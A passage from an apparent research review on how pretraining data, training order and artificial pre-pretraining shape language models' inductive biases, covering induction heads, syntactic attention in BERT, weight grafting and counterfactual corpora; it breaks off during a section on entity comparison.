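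The percentages depend on how strongly the search penalizes larger selections, and a component that one set of predictions doesn't need may be important for others. Even so, a new learner might rely on something the original model hardly uses, since a linear probe favours features that change the activations a lot, regardless of how much they contribute to the model's own predictions.

### The induction circuit

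An induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern that has appeared only once. Given the sequence "7 K 3 7", the circuit predicts "K". An attention head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, records in the vector at "K" that the token before it was "7". At the second "7", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that information and raises the score of "K" as the next token. The circuit normally needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

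Researchers detect induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated twice. Phrases memorized from the training corpus don't help predict random tokens, so a head that consistently attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence is probably matching the pattern. Aoyama and colleagues used the average strength of this attention to determine when induction heads form, both in small GPT-2 models they trained on up to 1 billion tokens and in Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

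The number of tokens before the heads form depends on the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences per update, and the context length $C$, the number of tokens per sequence:

$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size had no significant effect. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that the circuit forms after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about 820 million tokens, or 390 updates. With a larger batch, the circuit therefore forms after more tokens but fewer updates, so it can appear at very different points in two runs on the same corpus.

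Ge and colleagues date induction features in Pythia-6.9B much later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The dates don't necessarily conflict, because a head can match repeated tokens before the middle layer contains a distinct feature for doing so in particular contexts. But the date when induction appears in a given model depends on whether heads or features are measured.

The training text determines whether induction heads form. When Aoyama and colleagues selected passages with more repeated token pairs, the heads became stronger and developed faster once they had started forming, but they didn't start forming significantly earlier. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

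To separate two kinds of repetition, they generated training text from the pair frequencies of natural text. Frequency, $P_A$, is how often a token recurs after having been followed by some other token. Reliability, $P_B$, is how often the same token then follows again. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was roughly

$$P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

Induction heads require a reliability of about 37% when the frequency is 10%, and about 89% when the frequency is 1%. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not with a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, although pairs repeated at 9% of positions in both cases.

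In fully artificial text, no heads formed by this measure if each token was independent of the one before it, even when repetition was frequent and reliable. Near the boundary, it also helped if a few tokens were very common and if tokens fell into categories, as words do in natural language.

Architecture also affects how many induction heads form. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying earlier text. At 1.7 billion parameters, such a model had 4 induction heads when tested on a short sequence, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but it copied better. If the design already includes a way to copy, training puts less pressure on the network to learn one.

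### What the circuit does for in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked the sudden formation of induction heads to a simultaneous improvement in in-context learning. The timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other. The presence of these heads is also weak evidence that a model depends on them. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), eight small models all had strong induction heads, but disabling the strongest head clearly reduced copying in only three of them. Other heads may have compensated in the other five, so this test can miss a circuit that the model uses.

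Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters, one in the usual way and one whose loss ignored every token that completed a repeated pair, which was 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time and the altered model 13.3%. A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so the drop depended on which tokens were ignored, not just how many.

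On 34 tasks that copying cannot solve, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. The altered model should have failed these tasks if in-context learning in general required induction. It still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the result is evidence against a strong link but does not rule out a weaker one.

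The same experiment also gives some evidence that training on repeated text biased the ordinary model towards answers already in the prompt, even when the task called for a new one. In several tasks, the correct answer often appeared among the examples in the prompt, so a model could succeed by repeating it. When the experimenters excluded such examples, the ordinary model's average score fell to 15.1%, while the altered model's rose to 22.1%. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's score fell from 39.2% to 4.7%. The main comparison used one seed, but a larger pair of models showed similar trends.

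### Attention that follows syntax

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed an internal structure during training to find out what depended on it. They studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, a pattern the paper calls syntactic attention structure. When BERT predicts "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head might attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly".

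The attention pattern appeared abruptly in all three training runs, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The model's ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences improved shortly afterwards. This order suggests that the ability depends on the pattern, but both could have a common cause, and the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the models' abilities across different training seeds.

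Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked words } i,j} \gamma(i,j)$$

Here $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention any head gives between two grammatically linked words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps. The grammar score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical version, and the fine-tuning score is an average over several language tasks.

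| Training | Prediction loss | Grammar | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern during training weakened the model's grammar. This is better evidence that the model uses the pattern than disabling heads in a finished model, which can fail because its other components have adapted to those heads, even if it could have learned the task without them. However, the suppressed model still scored well above the chance level of 50%, so it had learned some grammar in another way. The penalty may also have restricted the model's access to informative nearby words, whether or not their grammatical relation mattered. Promoting the pattern did not improve the model's grammar.

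The effect of the suppression depended on when it ended. Without the pattern, the model began to adopt another strategy at around 6,000 steps, apparently one that treats the text more like an unordered collection of words. Ending the suppression well before this point made the syntactic pattern form sooner and more strongly than usual, though the small advantage this gave the model disappeared with longer training. Continuing the suppression past this point prevented the pattern's sudden rise, so an early strategy can block a later one. Ending the suppression during the transition produced the worst models.

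The intervention changed how well BERT performed after fine-tuning, but the scores don't show which rule it would learn from ambiguous data. Fine-tuning all four versions of BERT on the ambiguous tasks that Warstadt and colleagues gave to RoBERTa would test this directly.

Şahin and colleagues later used a similar method and found that suppressing induction left most non-copying abilities intact, whereas suppressing syntactic attention had damaged the abilities that normally follow it. Changes that occur close together in training therefore do not always depend on each other. Aoyama and colleagues note that batch size affects the timing of syntactic attention much as it affects that of induction heads, so the steps at which BERT changed may not apply to other training runs.

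### Structures that help fine-tuning generalize

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo" may correctly answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, even though the fine-tuning data never mention the language. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) propose that fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo in certain weights. They suggest that components already present before fine-tuning, which they call extractive structures, then recognize "John Doe" in the question, retrieve "Tokyo" from those weights, and convert it to "Japanese".

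Feng and colleagues' first test used two kinds of implication. In the first, as in the Japanese example, the model has to start from the new fact and add one it already knows. In the second, it has to start from a known fact and add the new one. For example, if it learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, it should be able to name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple. The researchers froze some layers of OLMo-7B during fine-tuning and measured how many wrong answers the model ranked above the correct one. Without fine-tuning, that number is about 9.

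| Frozen layers | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts in the fine-tuning data perfectly as long as some layers could change, but it generalized from them differently depending on which layers stored them. The choice of layers therefore changed its inductive bias without changing how well it fitted the training data.

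Feng and colleagues tested where the extractive structures come from by simulating part of pretraining with invented facts. They assigned each city an animal, such as a tiger for Tokyo, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". A model that has already learned the first sentence when it trains on the second can learn a reusable step from city to animal, whereas a model that trains on the second sentence first can only memorize that John Doe goes with the tiger.

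Experimenters trained copies of the model on the same sentences in different orders. All the copies learned the sentences, and the experimenters then fine-tuned them on "dax" facts about new people. Copies that had learned the facts first, or facts and implications mixed together, were much better at inferring the new people's animals than copies that had learned the implications first. Because the text was the same, this difference must come from its order. The copies that had learned the implications first still generalized slightly, which the theory doesn't explain.

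In the weight-grafting test, they isolated the change that occurred while a model learned the implications and added it to another copy trained on different facts. If $W_F$ are the weights after learning the original facts, $W_{F,I}$ the weights after also learning their implications, and $W_{F'}$ the weights after learning the different facts, then

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + (W_{F,I} - W_F)$$

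If the transferred weights contain the step from Tokyo to the tiger, a second copy that had learned that Jane Doe goes with Tokyo should now link her to the tiger. After the transfer, the average number of wrong answers ranked above the correct one fell from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the experimenters transferred the weight change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, and the average was 8.38. The main transfer also carried over some of the links between the original people and their animals, so the model had partly memorized the implications as well.

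These experiments come closest to supporting a claim about which solution a model will learn in later training. The model could fit the fine-tuning data equally well by only memorizing a new fact or by also drawing its implications, and earlier training determined which it did. But this choice differs from one between sentiment and topic, and the simulated pretraining was small, with 80 invented people in the grafting test. The results were also sensitive to the learning rate. However, the order and grafting tests gave similar results in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

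*Dynamic Weight Grafting* reports that a model can retrieve a fact learned in fine-tuning while it processes a person's name or just before it answers. Some models need to do both, while for others one is enough. This broadly agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that early and late layers support different conclusions.

Fine-tuning cannot always teach a model to use facts it memorized during pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model memorized invented biographies almost perfectly during pretraining. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it failed to answer questions about the other half. It did better on these questions when the pretraining data presented the biographies in varied ways, such as with different wording.

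*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measures how easily a linear probe can read known facts before fine-tuning. One test checks whether a model that has learned to associate Paris with "crab" extends the association to Munich. Linear readability predicted such generalization better than the model's recall of the facts did, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall, the number of facts in the relation and how often their subjects occurred. This result resembles the earlier findings on extractability, which are also correlations.

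## Training on artificial data before natural text

Pre-pretraining is a short training stage, usually on artificial data, that comes before ordinary pretraining. Artificial data can isolate one known structure. A string of matched brackets, for example, contains no words or facts. If a model learns English differently after training on such strings, the cause is either their structure or a side effect of the additional training. Controls such as training on random strings can rule out many side effects. If the structure is the cause, the experimenter has deliberately given the model an inductive bias.

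Most of these experiments measure how much natural text a model needs, after training on artificial data, to predict language well. This measures inductive bias in the broad sense of a tendency to learn some regularities sooner than others. It does not directly show which of two features the model would use when the data are ambiguous between them.

### Nested and crossing brackets

In a Dyck language, every opening bracket has a closing partner, and the bracket that opened last must close first, as in "([{}])". Shuffle-Dyck drops the second rule, so pairs can cross, as in "([{])}". In natural language, clauses inside other clauses resemble nested brackets. Crossing links are rarer in grammar, though Swiss German has them. They are common between pronouns and the people they refer to.

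Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained copies of a small GPT-2 on a billion tokens of either nested or crossing brackets, then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque. As controls, they used random tokens and blocks of ten random tokens, with each block appearing twice in a row. In all three languages, the models trained first on crossing brackets predicted text best, followed by those trained first on nested brackets, repeated blocks and random tokens. The distances between matching brackets were similar in both bracket languages, so distance does not explain the difference. Replacing 1% of the nested brackets with crossing ones also improved prediction.

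### The same loss with a third less text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 30 million tokens of Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matched brackets, and then on English web text. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on the web text reached after 1.63 billion. This is a reduction of 33%, with each bracket token replacing about 17 tokens of English.

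Experiments with a smaller Pythia model suggest that the structure of the brackets matters. Training first on random strings made the model worse at predicting English than having no first stage, and training first on ordinary web text helped less than either kind of bracket string. Hu and colleagues also generated strings with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as Shuffle-Dyck but without its bracket-matching rule. These helped less than Shuffle-Dyck, though matching the frequencies of triples helped more than matching pairs, and matching pairs helped more than matching single tokens. The benefit also shrank when the bracket stage went on too long.

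The smaller models were also more accurate on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences when they were trained on brackets first, but not when trained on extra web text first.

To test whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets, Hu and colleagues identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the model had trained on English, they disabled the other half. The model predicted English better with only the bracket heads than with only a random half or only the other half. It did better still with all its heads, so the other heads also help it predict English.

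Hu and colleagues proposed that a good first-stage language has hierarchical structure and follows rules that a transformer can learn for strings of any length. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tested a bracket language that fails the formal version of the second condition but has markers showing which brackets belong together. Over three seeds, it saved 31% of training steps, compared with 29% for Shuffle-Dyck. This difference is well within the variation between seeds, but a language can evidently help without meeting the second condition. The markers may help by making each bracket's match easier to find.

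In this replication, grammar scores rose only slightly, from 75.8% without a first stage to 76.4% with either language. A more elaborate artificial language, with patterns modelled on agreement and word movement, left grammar scores about the same but made the models more resistant to learning from reversed text than Shuffle-Dyck did. That looks more like a bias towards one kind of language than a general head start.

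The artificial data need not resemble language. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple algorithms, such as ones that sort a list or remove its duplicates. A first stage of 2.1 million tokens, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the later training data, was enough to improve results on web text, code and mathematics. With the best amount of artificial data, models reached the same loss as models that skipped this stage, using 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The benefits appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

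Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the first stage helped only by improving the scale of the weights. On small algorithmic tasks, shuffling the trained weights within each layer preserved their sizes but removed most of the benefit. The layers that helped most depended on what the model learned next. For natural text, copying only the MLP layers into a new model worked better than copying the whole network, and reduced the web text needed from 55% to 42%. For pure code, the attention layers mattered more.

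### Seeds, tokenizers and starting weights

The main reported saving, 33%, came from a single run. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) repeated the experiment in English, Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch and Finnish, with three model sizes, two tokenizers and three seeds. Changing only the seed often turned a gain into a loss.

The reported results for the smallest models cover 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokenizer. All three seeds gained in 20 combinations and lost in six, and the other 22 had mixed results. If every run had been equally likely to gain or lose, all three seeds would have gained in about six combinations and lost in about six. The average effect therefore seems real, but it depends heavily on the tokenizer. With the Llama tokenizer, 15 of 24 combinations gained every time and one lost every time, while with the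 Gemma tokenizer five gained every time and five lost every time.

The encoding of the brackets may explain some of this. Each bracket was a number, such as 81 for an opening bracket and 209 for its partner. The Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the model had to recognize the brackets before it could learn how they match. The most reliable setup was the Llama tokenizer with 128 types of nested bracket, which helped in all three runs for every language. Languages with more crossing links did not benefit more from crossing brackets.

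In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic problem that the ordinary model may have had a poor start. They reproduced a result from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which used patterns on a grid as first-stage data. At each step, a small random network gives every cell in the grid a new value that depends on its neighbours. To predict the next grid, a model has to infer the network's rule from earlier grids.

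With the original settings, training on the grids first improved perplexity by 5.4%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Stern and colleagues then changed the standard deviation of the random starting vectors for tokens from 1 to 0.02. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the grids disappeared. An apparent bias from artificial data can therefore be partly compensation for badly chosen starting weights.

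Even with better starting weights, a model with 336 million parameters benefited from training on brackets and grids first when only 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text followed. With 1 billion tokens, the benefit disappeared for the best starting weights but remained for the others.

These comparisons gave the pre-pretrained models extra computation. When Stern and colleagues gave all the models the same total computation, artificial data never achieved a lower loss than natural text, even when the natural text was the same 100 million tokens repeated many times. They also found that earlier comparisons usually weakened the natural-text control by resetting the optimizer between a first stage of natural text and the main training.

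Results at larger scale are more favourable. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. A model with 3 billion parameters trained first on Shuffle-Dyck averaged 62.3% after 63 billion tokens of natural data, while one trained without this step averaged 62.0% after 84 billion. The advantage remained at 100 billion tokens. But Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only one way of choosing the starting weights, and most of their comparisons used a single seed. Stern and colleagues found no such advantage on a similar range of benchmarks when they trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Repeating the larger experiment with better starting weights would show whether size explains the disagreement.

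The larger study also suggests that brackets may train retrieval more than grammar. Shuffle-Dyck improved recall of a list from earlier in the text in all 12 combinations of model size and training data, and in seven of them the gain was larger than the variation between checkpoints. Grammar scores improved by more than that variation in only one. This may be because matching a closing bracket requires finding the opening bracket, perhaps far back in the string. But training on the task of removing duplicates, which had helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this task requires remembering which tokens have occurred but not where, though that would not explain why it helped in the earlier experiments.

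### Finding the part that transfers

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, looked inside the network for the source of the benefit. They first trained donor transformers, each with 12 layers and 127 million parameters, on English, German or Turkish text, on Shuffle-Dyck, or on English with each word replaced by its part-of-speech label. They then discarded the tokenizer, the token vectors and the output matrix, which removed anything tied to particular words, and trained the rest of the network on new English text with a new tokenizer.

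An ordinary model trained on 10 million words of English had a perplexity of 250. For each kind of first-stage data, the table shows the best result from five donors trained on 1 to 100 million words.

| First-stage data | Reduction in perplexity after 10 million words | Perplexity after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 45.3 |
| Turkish | 37% | 46.5 |
| German | 35% | 45.7 |
| Parts of speech | 20% | 45.9 |
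| Shuffle-Dyck | 11% | 44.9 |

Turkish and German gave most of the early benefit that English did, so most of that benefit cannot come from knowledge of English. By 100 million words, the kinds of data had almost the same effect, with Shuffle-Dyck slightly ahead. After 300 million words, the model that began with 100 million words of English was only about 1% better than the ordinary model, which is within the variation between seeds. The best Shuffle-Dyck donor was still 3% better, but the other four ended within about 1% of the ordinary model, so the evidence for a lasting benefit from brackets is weak. A very short first stage could be harmful. Donors trained on 1 million words of natural text made perplexity 24 to 51% worse after 10 or 30 million words of English.

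Fittschen and colleagues suspected that the benefit came from the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by copying what followed last time. The English and part-of-speech donors formed this circuit in the first stage. Their advantage was greatest while only they had it, and mostly disappeared as the ordinary model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words of training. When the same English donor was trained further with three new seeds, the induction heads stayed in nearly the same places. Without a first stage, three runs from the same random network with different seeds formed them in entirely different places. Shuffle-Dyck produced no induction heads, so its smaller benefit must come from something else.

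To test whether the circuit caused the benefit, they grafted (copied) parts of the English donor into an otherwise random network. They also gave the same parts of the donor new random weights. The table shows how much of the donor's advantage remained after 30 million words of English.

| Parts changed | Grafted into a random network | Randomized in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
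| Six heads of the circuit | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six random heads | −12% | 97% |

Two of the six circuit heads are previous-token heads, and the other four are induction heads. The six heads and the first layer make up less than 8% of the model's parameters, but together they recover 79% of the benefit. Separately, the first layer recovers 14% and the heads recover 15%. The rest of the donor model provides almost no benefit without these parts.

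The heads need the first layer because its MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position. A previous-token head has to find the token one place back, whatever that token is. With this constant vector, its attention can depend on distance alone. The model's positional encoding divides the vectors that attention compares into 32 pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at a different speed as the position increases. If the vectors are otherwise constant, the attention score for a token $\Delta$ places back is

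$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{32} A_p \cos(\theta_p\Delta - \varphi_p)$$

where $\theta_p$ is the rotation per position, $A_p$ the strength of the pair and $\varphi_p$ an adjustable phase. Setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ turns each term into $A_p\cos(\theta_p(\Delta-1))$, which is greatest at $\Delta = 1$, the previous token.

A single pair is not enough to pick out the previous token. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per position, so with a strength of 1 its term is 1 at the previous token but also 0.96 seven places back. The next pair rotates by 0.75 radians per position, and its term seven places back is −0.21, so combining several fast pairs leaves a clear peak only at the previous token. The slowest pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so they can lower all nearby scores by about the same amount, leaving only the previous token's score above zero.

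The strongest previous-token head worked as before when Fittschen and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its average, but it stopped working when they removed the output altogether.

### Building the circuit by hand

The weights copied in grafting may also have carried some information about English, so Fittschen and colleagues wrote the circuit into a random network by hand. They measured the donor's circuit on random tokens to find which heads it used and how strongly each acted, but copied none of its weights.

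In the hand-built circuit, three heads in the first layer record which token is at each position, and the MLP supplies the constant vector. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads then match and copy tokens as in any induction circuit. These six heads did this on random tokens before the network was trained.

After 30 million words of English, the network with the hand-built circuit had a median perplexity of 70.5 over three seeds, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for an ordinary model. It therefore achieved 102% of the donor's gain over the ordinary model ((88.4 − 70.5) / (88.4 − 70.9)). The extra 2% is within the variation between seeds.

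The hand-built circuit contains no knowledge of any language. It matches tokens by identity, so it works equally well on English, Turkish or random symbols. It still gave the model the donor's entire advantage at this stage, so the computation alone is enough to produce that advantage. The added weights are unlikely to have helped just by making the model easier to train, because they had the same scale as random weights and grafting random heads helped much less. In Bayesian terms, the circuit raises the prior odds that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before.

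The hand-built circuit was tested only at 30 million words, in one small architecture, and only on perplexity. The result doesn't show what the English donor contributed after 10 million words, when its advantage was largest, or what larger models would carry over.

### Benefits that perplexity misses

Two models can have the same perplexity and still differ in what they learn next. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to work out what was left in a simulated stack after a series of instructions. A stack removes the newest item first, so after "add A, add B, remove one, add C" it contains A and C. A queue would contain B and C because it removes the oldest item first.

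The stack data made up about 1% of the training tokens and did not improve perplexity. But after fine-tuning on multi-step questions, a 135-million-parameter model scored up to 3.9 points higher on F1, which measures how well the words in its answer match the correct answer. The improvement was concentrated in questions where each step depends on the one before, and there was no consistent benefit on questions that compare separate facts. Training on queue data first led to similar perplexity but worse results than skipping the first stage, so extra practice or a general warm-up is unlikely to explain the improvement from the stack data.

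The benefit also depended on timing. Shinnick and colleagues inserted the same stack training at the start of pretraining, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end. It helped most at the start, less in the middle and not at all at the end. When they fine-tuned later checkpoints, the model that had started with the stack did better at every one, up to 2.7 billion tokens into natural text.

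On a synthetic task that requires following a chain of links, random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones gave only a small part of the benefit. This answers Stern and colleagues' objection for that task, but Shinnick and colleagues did not repeat the control for the natural questions.

### When an installed bias lasts

An installed bias stops helping once the model has learned the same thing from ordinary text. For copying, Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads form predicts when this happens. With Fittschen and colleagues' small batches, it gives about 39 million tokens, or 27 million words, which agrees with the 15 to 30 million words they observed. With Yamaguchi and colleagues' much larger batches, it gives about 690 million tokens. The same copying circuit could therefore save more text in a run with large batches, but it is unlikely to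 explain an advantage that remains after 100 billion tokens. If that advantage is real, the model must have learned something from the brackets that it learns more slowly from text, or the brackets must have led it to a different solution.

The stack experiment is better evidence that training on artificial data first leads a model to a different solution, because the same training had no benefit when it came after pretraining. Similarly, in BERT, a strategy that formed early could block a later one. But the stack models were small, and their advantage might still fade with more text.

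Stern and colleagues argue that installed biases do not survive, because models forget the first-stage data. Their models became worse at predicting brackets, grids or code as soon as natural text replaced them. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented the decline but did not reliably improve the prediction of English. Yet performance on the old data is a poor measure of whether a bias has survived, because a model can lose the ability to predict brackets but keep a computation it learned from them, as the reused attention heads in Hu and colleagues' experiment suggest.

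It is still unclear whether training on brackets gives models a lasting preference for grammatical features, since the improvements in grammar were small or unstable and none of these experiments used an ambiguous task. If it does, bracket-trained models should need fewer counterexamples than ordinary ones to adopt the linguistic rule in Warstadt and colleagues' tasks. If this advantage were present after 100 million words of text but gone after 30 billion, then the brackets would only have helped models acquire earlier a bias that they also learn from ordinary pretraining.

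## Changing what the pretraining corpus contains

Researchers can test whether a certain kind of text causes a bias by training two copies of a model on corpora that differ only in that text, with the same architecture, starting weights and training schedule. The altered corpus, called a counterfactual corpus, may have sentences removed, rewritten or added. The 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues tested for stereotypes differed in many ways at once, so their results can't be attributed to a particular kind of text.

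### Word order without direct examples

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs" rather than "fluffy two dogs", and "these two dogs" rather than "two these dogs". The order reflects the meaning: "fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" counts the fluffy dogs, and "these" picks out the whole group. Of 576 languages sampled, 472 follow the same principle, with words like "fluffy" closest to the noun and words like "these" furthest away. People also tend to follow it in artificial languages, even if they have learned only phrases with one such word.

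Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, tested whether language models develop this preference without direct examples. They used a parser to find nouns with more than one kind of modifier in 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They then rewrote the sentences containing those nouns, about 2.5% of the total, so that each noun kept only one kind. A sentence about "these two dogs" would become one about "these dogs" and another about "two dogs". They trained transformers with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters on this corpus, using five seeds for each size, and compared the probabilities of the two possible orders in 150 phrases.

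The smallest model preferred the human-like order in 76.0% of phrases, the middle one in 73.3% and the largest in 70.0%. The smallest model favored that order by an average of 1.12 nats, or odds of about 3 to 1. The decline with size is weak evidence about larger models in general, because the larger models here were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld report no comparison with models trained on the original corpus, so it is unclear how much stronger the preference would have been with direct examples.

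The models' preference for the human-like order was strongest in phrases like "these two dogs", where the two smaller models chose it 94% of the time. It was weakest in phrases like "these fluffy dogs", where people typically show the strongest preference. The models may therefore have acquired a similar preference in a different way.

The models may have learned the order of modifiers from word associations. Adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numerals are, and numerals more closely than "these" or "those", so a learner might put the most closely associated word next to the noun. But this predicted the models' choices only 52 to 54% of the time. The models could also have learned the order from articles, which the filter did not count as modifiers. "The two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" could both stay in the corpus, and a model that treats "these" like "the" could learn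 to put "these" first. This would explain the preference for "these two dogs", but not why the preference for "these fluffy dogs" was so much weaker.

### Related sentences or the learner itself

A preference that develops without direct examples may come from related sentences in the corpus or from the model's architecture, optimizer or training objective. Removing the related sentences as well could help distinguish these explanations, but it is hard to know in advance which sentences are related.

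Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change without a particular training sentence. For sentence $i$ in a corpus of $N$ sentences, the basic estimate is

$$\text{influence}_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the sentence, $q$ is the gradient of its loss on a grammatical test, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. The estimate is high when the weight changes that help the model predict the sentence also improve its score on the test.

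Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical patterns in five models with 67 million parameters. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models without these sentences and, as a control, without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences mattered mainly for the pattern they were selected for, since removing those selected for a different pattern typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

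Many of the influential sentences shared part of the structure of the pattern they supported. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped the models choose "themselves" over "itself" in harder sentences, where a clause separates the pronoun from its subject. Because Dai and colleagues left the direct examples in the corpus, their experiment shows that related sentences contribute to a preference, but not that they are enough without the direct examples.

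To find the source of the word-order preference, researchers could remove both the phrases with several modifiers and the most influential remaining sentences. If the preference then disappeared, but survived the removal of random sentences, it probably came from the corpus. If it survived both removals, it could come from the learner, or from evidence spread too thinly to remove. Reversing the related evidence would be a stronger test. If the models learn the position of "these" from "the", moving every article after its noun should change their preference. Training a recurrent network on the same text would show whether the preference depends on the transformer architecture.

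Some preferences do seem to need direct examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing one of four grammatical patterns from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the two largest corpora, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. The clearest case involves words such as "anymore", which fits in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on this pattern fell from 86% to 54%. But such words rarely appear outside the pattern, so the filter probably also removed most examples of the words themselves. The word-order study avoided this problem because it kept every modifier in simpler phrases.

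Researchers can also write new rules into a corpus and compare how well models learn them. Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, trained GPT-2 on 18 versions of the same English film subtitles. Each version used a different rule for adding a marker to subjects, objects or both. Many human languages have such markers and tend to use them only on unusual subjects or objects. For example, most objects are inanimate, so a language might mark only the animate ones.

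The models learned rules of this kind better than their reverses, with an average accuracy of about 85% compared with 68% for rules that depended on only the subject or only the object. Human languages also mark objects much more often than subjects, but the models showed no strong preference for marking objects. Human-like preferences in a model may therefore have several sources. Even the preference for marking unusual cases doesn't come from the learner alone, since the corpus determines which cases are unusual.

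### Frequency, position and the correct answer

When asked whether France or Brazil is larger, a model can compare their areas. It might also choose the country it has encountered more often, or always choose the one named first. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tracked these strategies in networks with GPT-2's design and 163 million parameters. They tested every pair of countries in both orders and fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

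$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first country})}{P(\text{second country})} = b_0 + b_1\ln\frac{\text{mentions}_1}{\text{mentions}_2} + b_2\ln\frac{\text{area}_1}{\text{area}_2}$$

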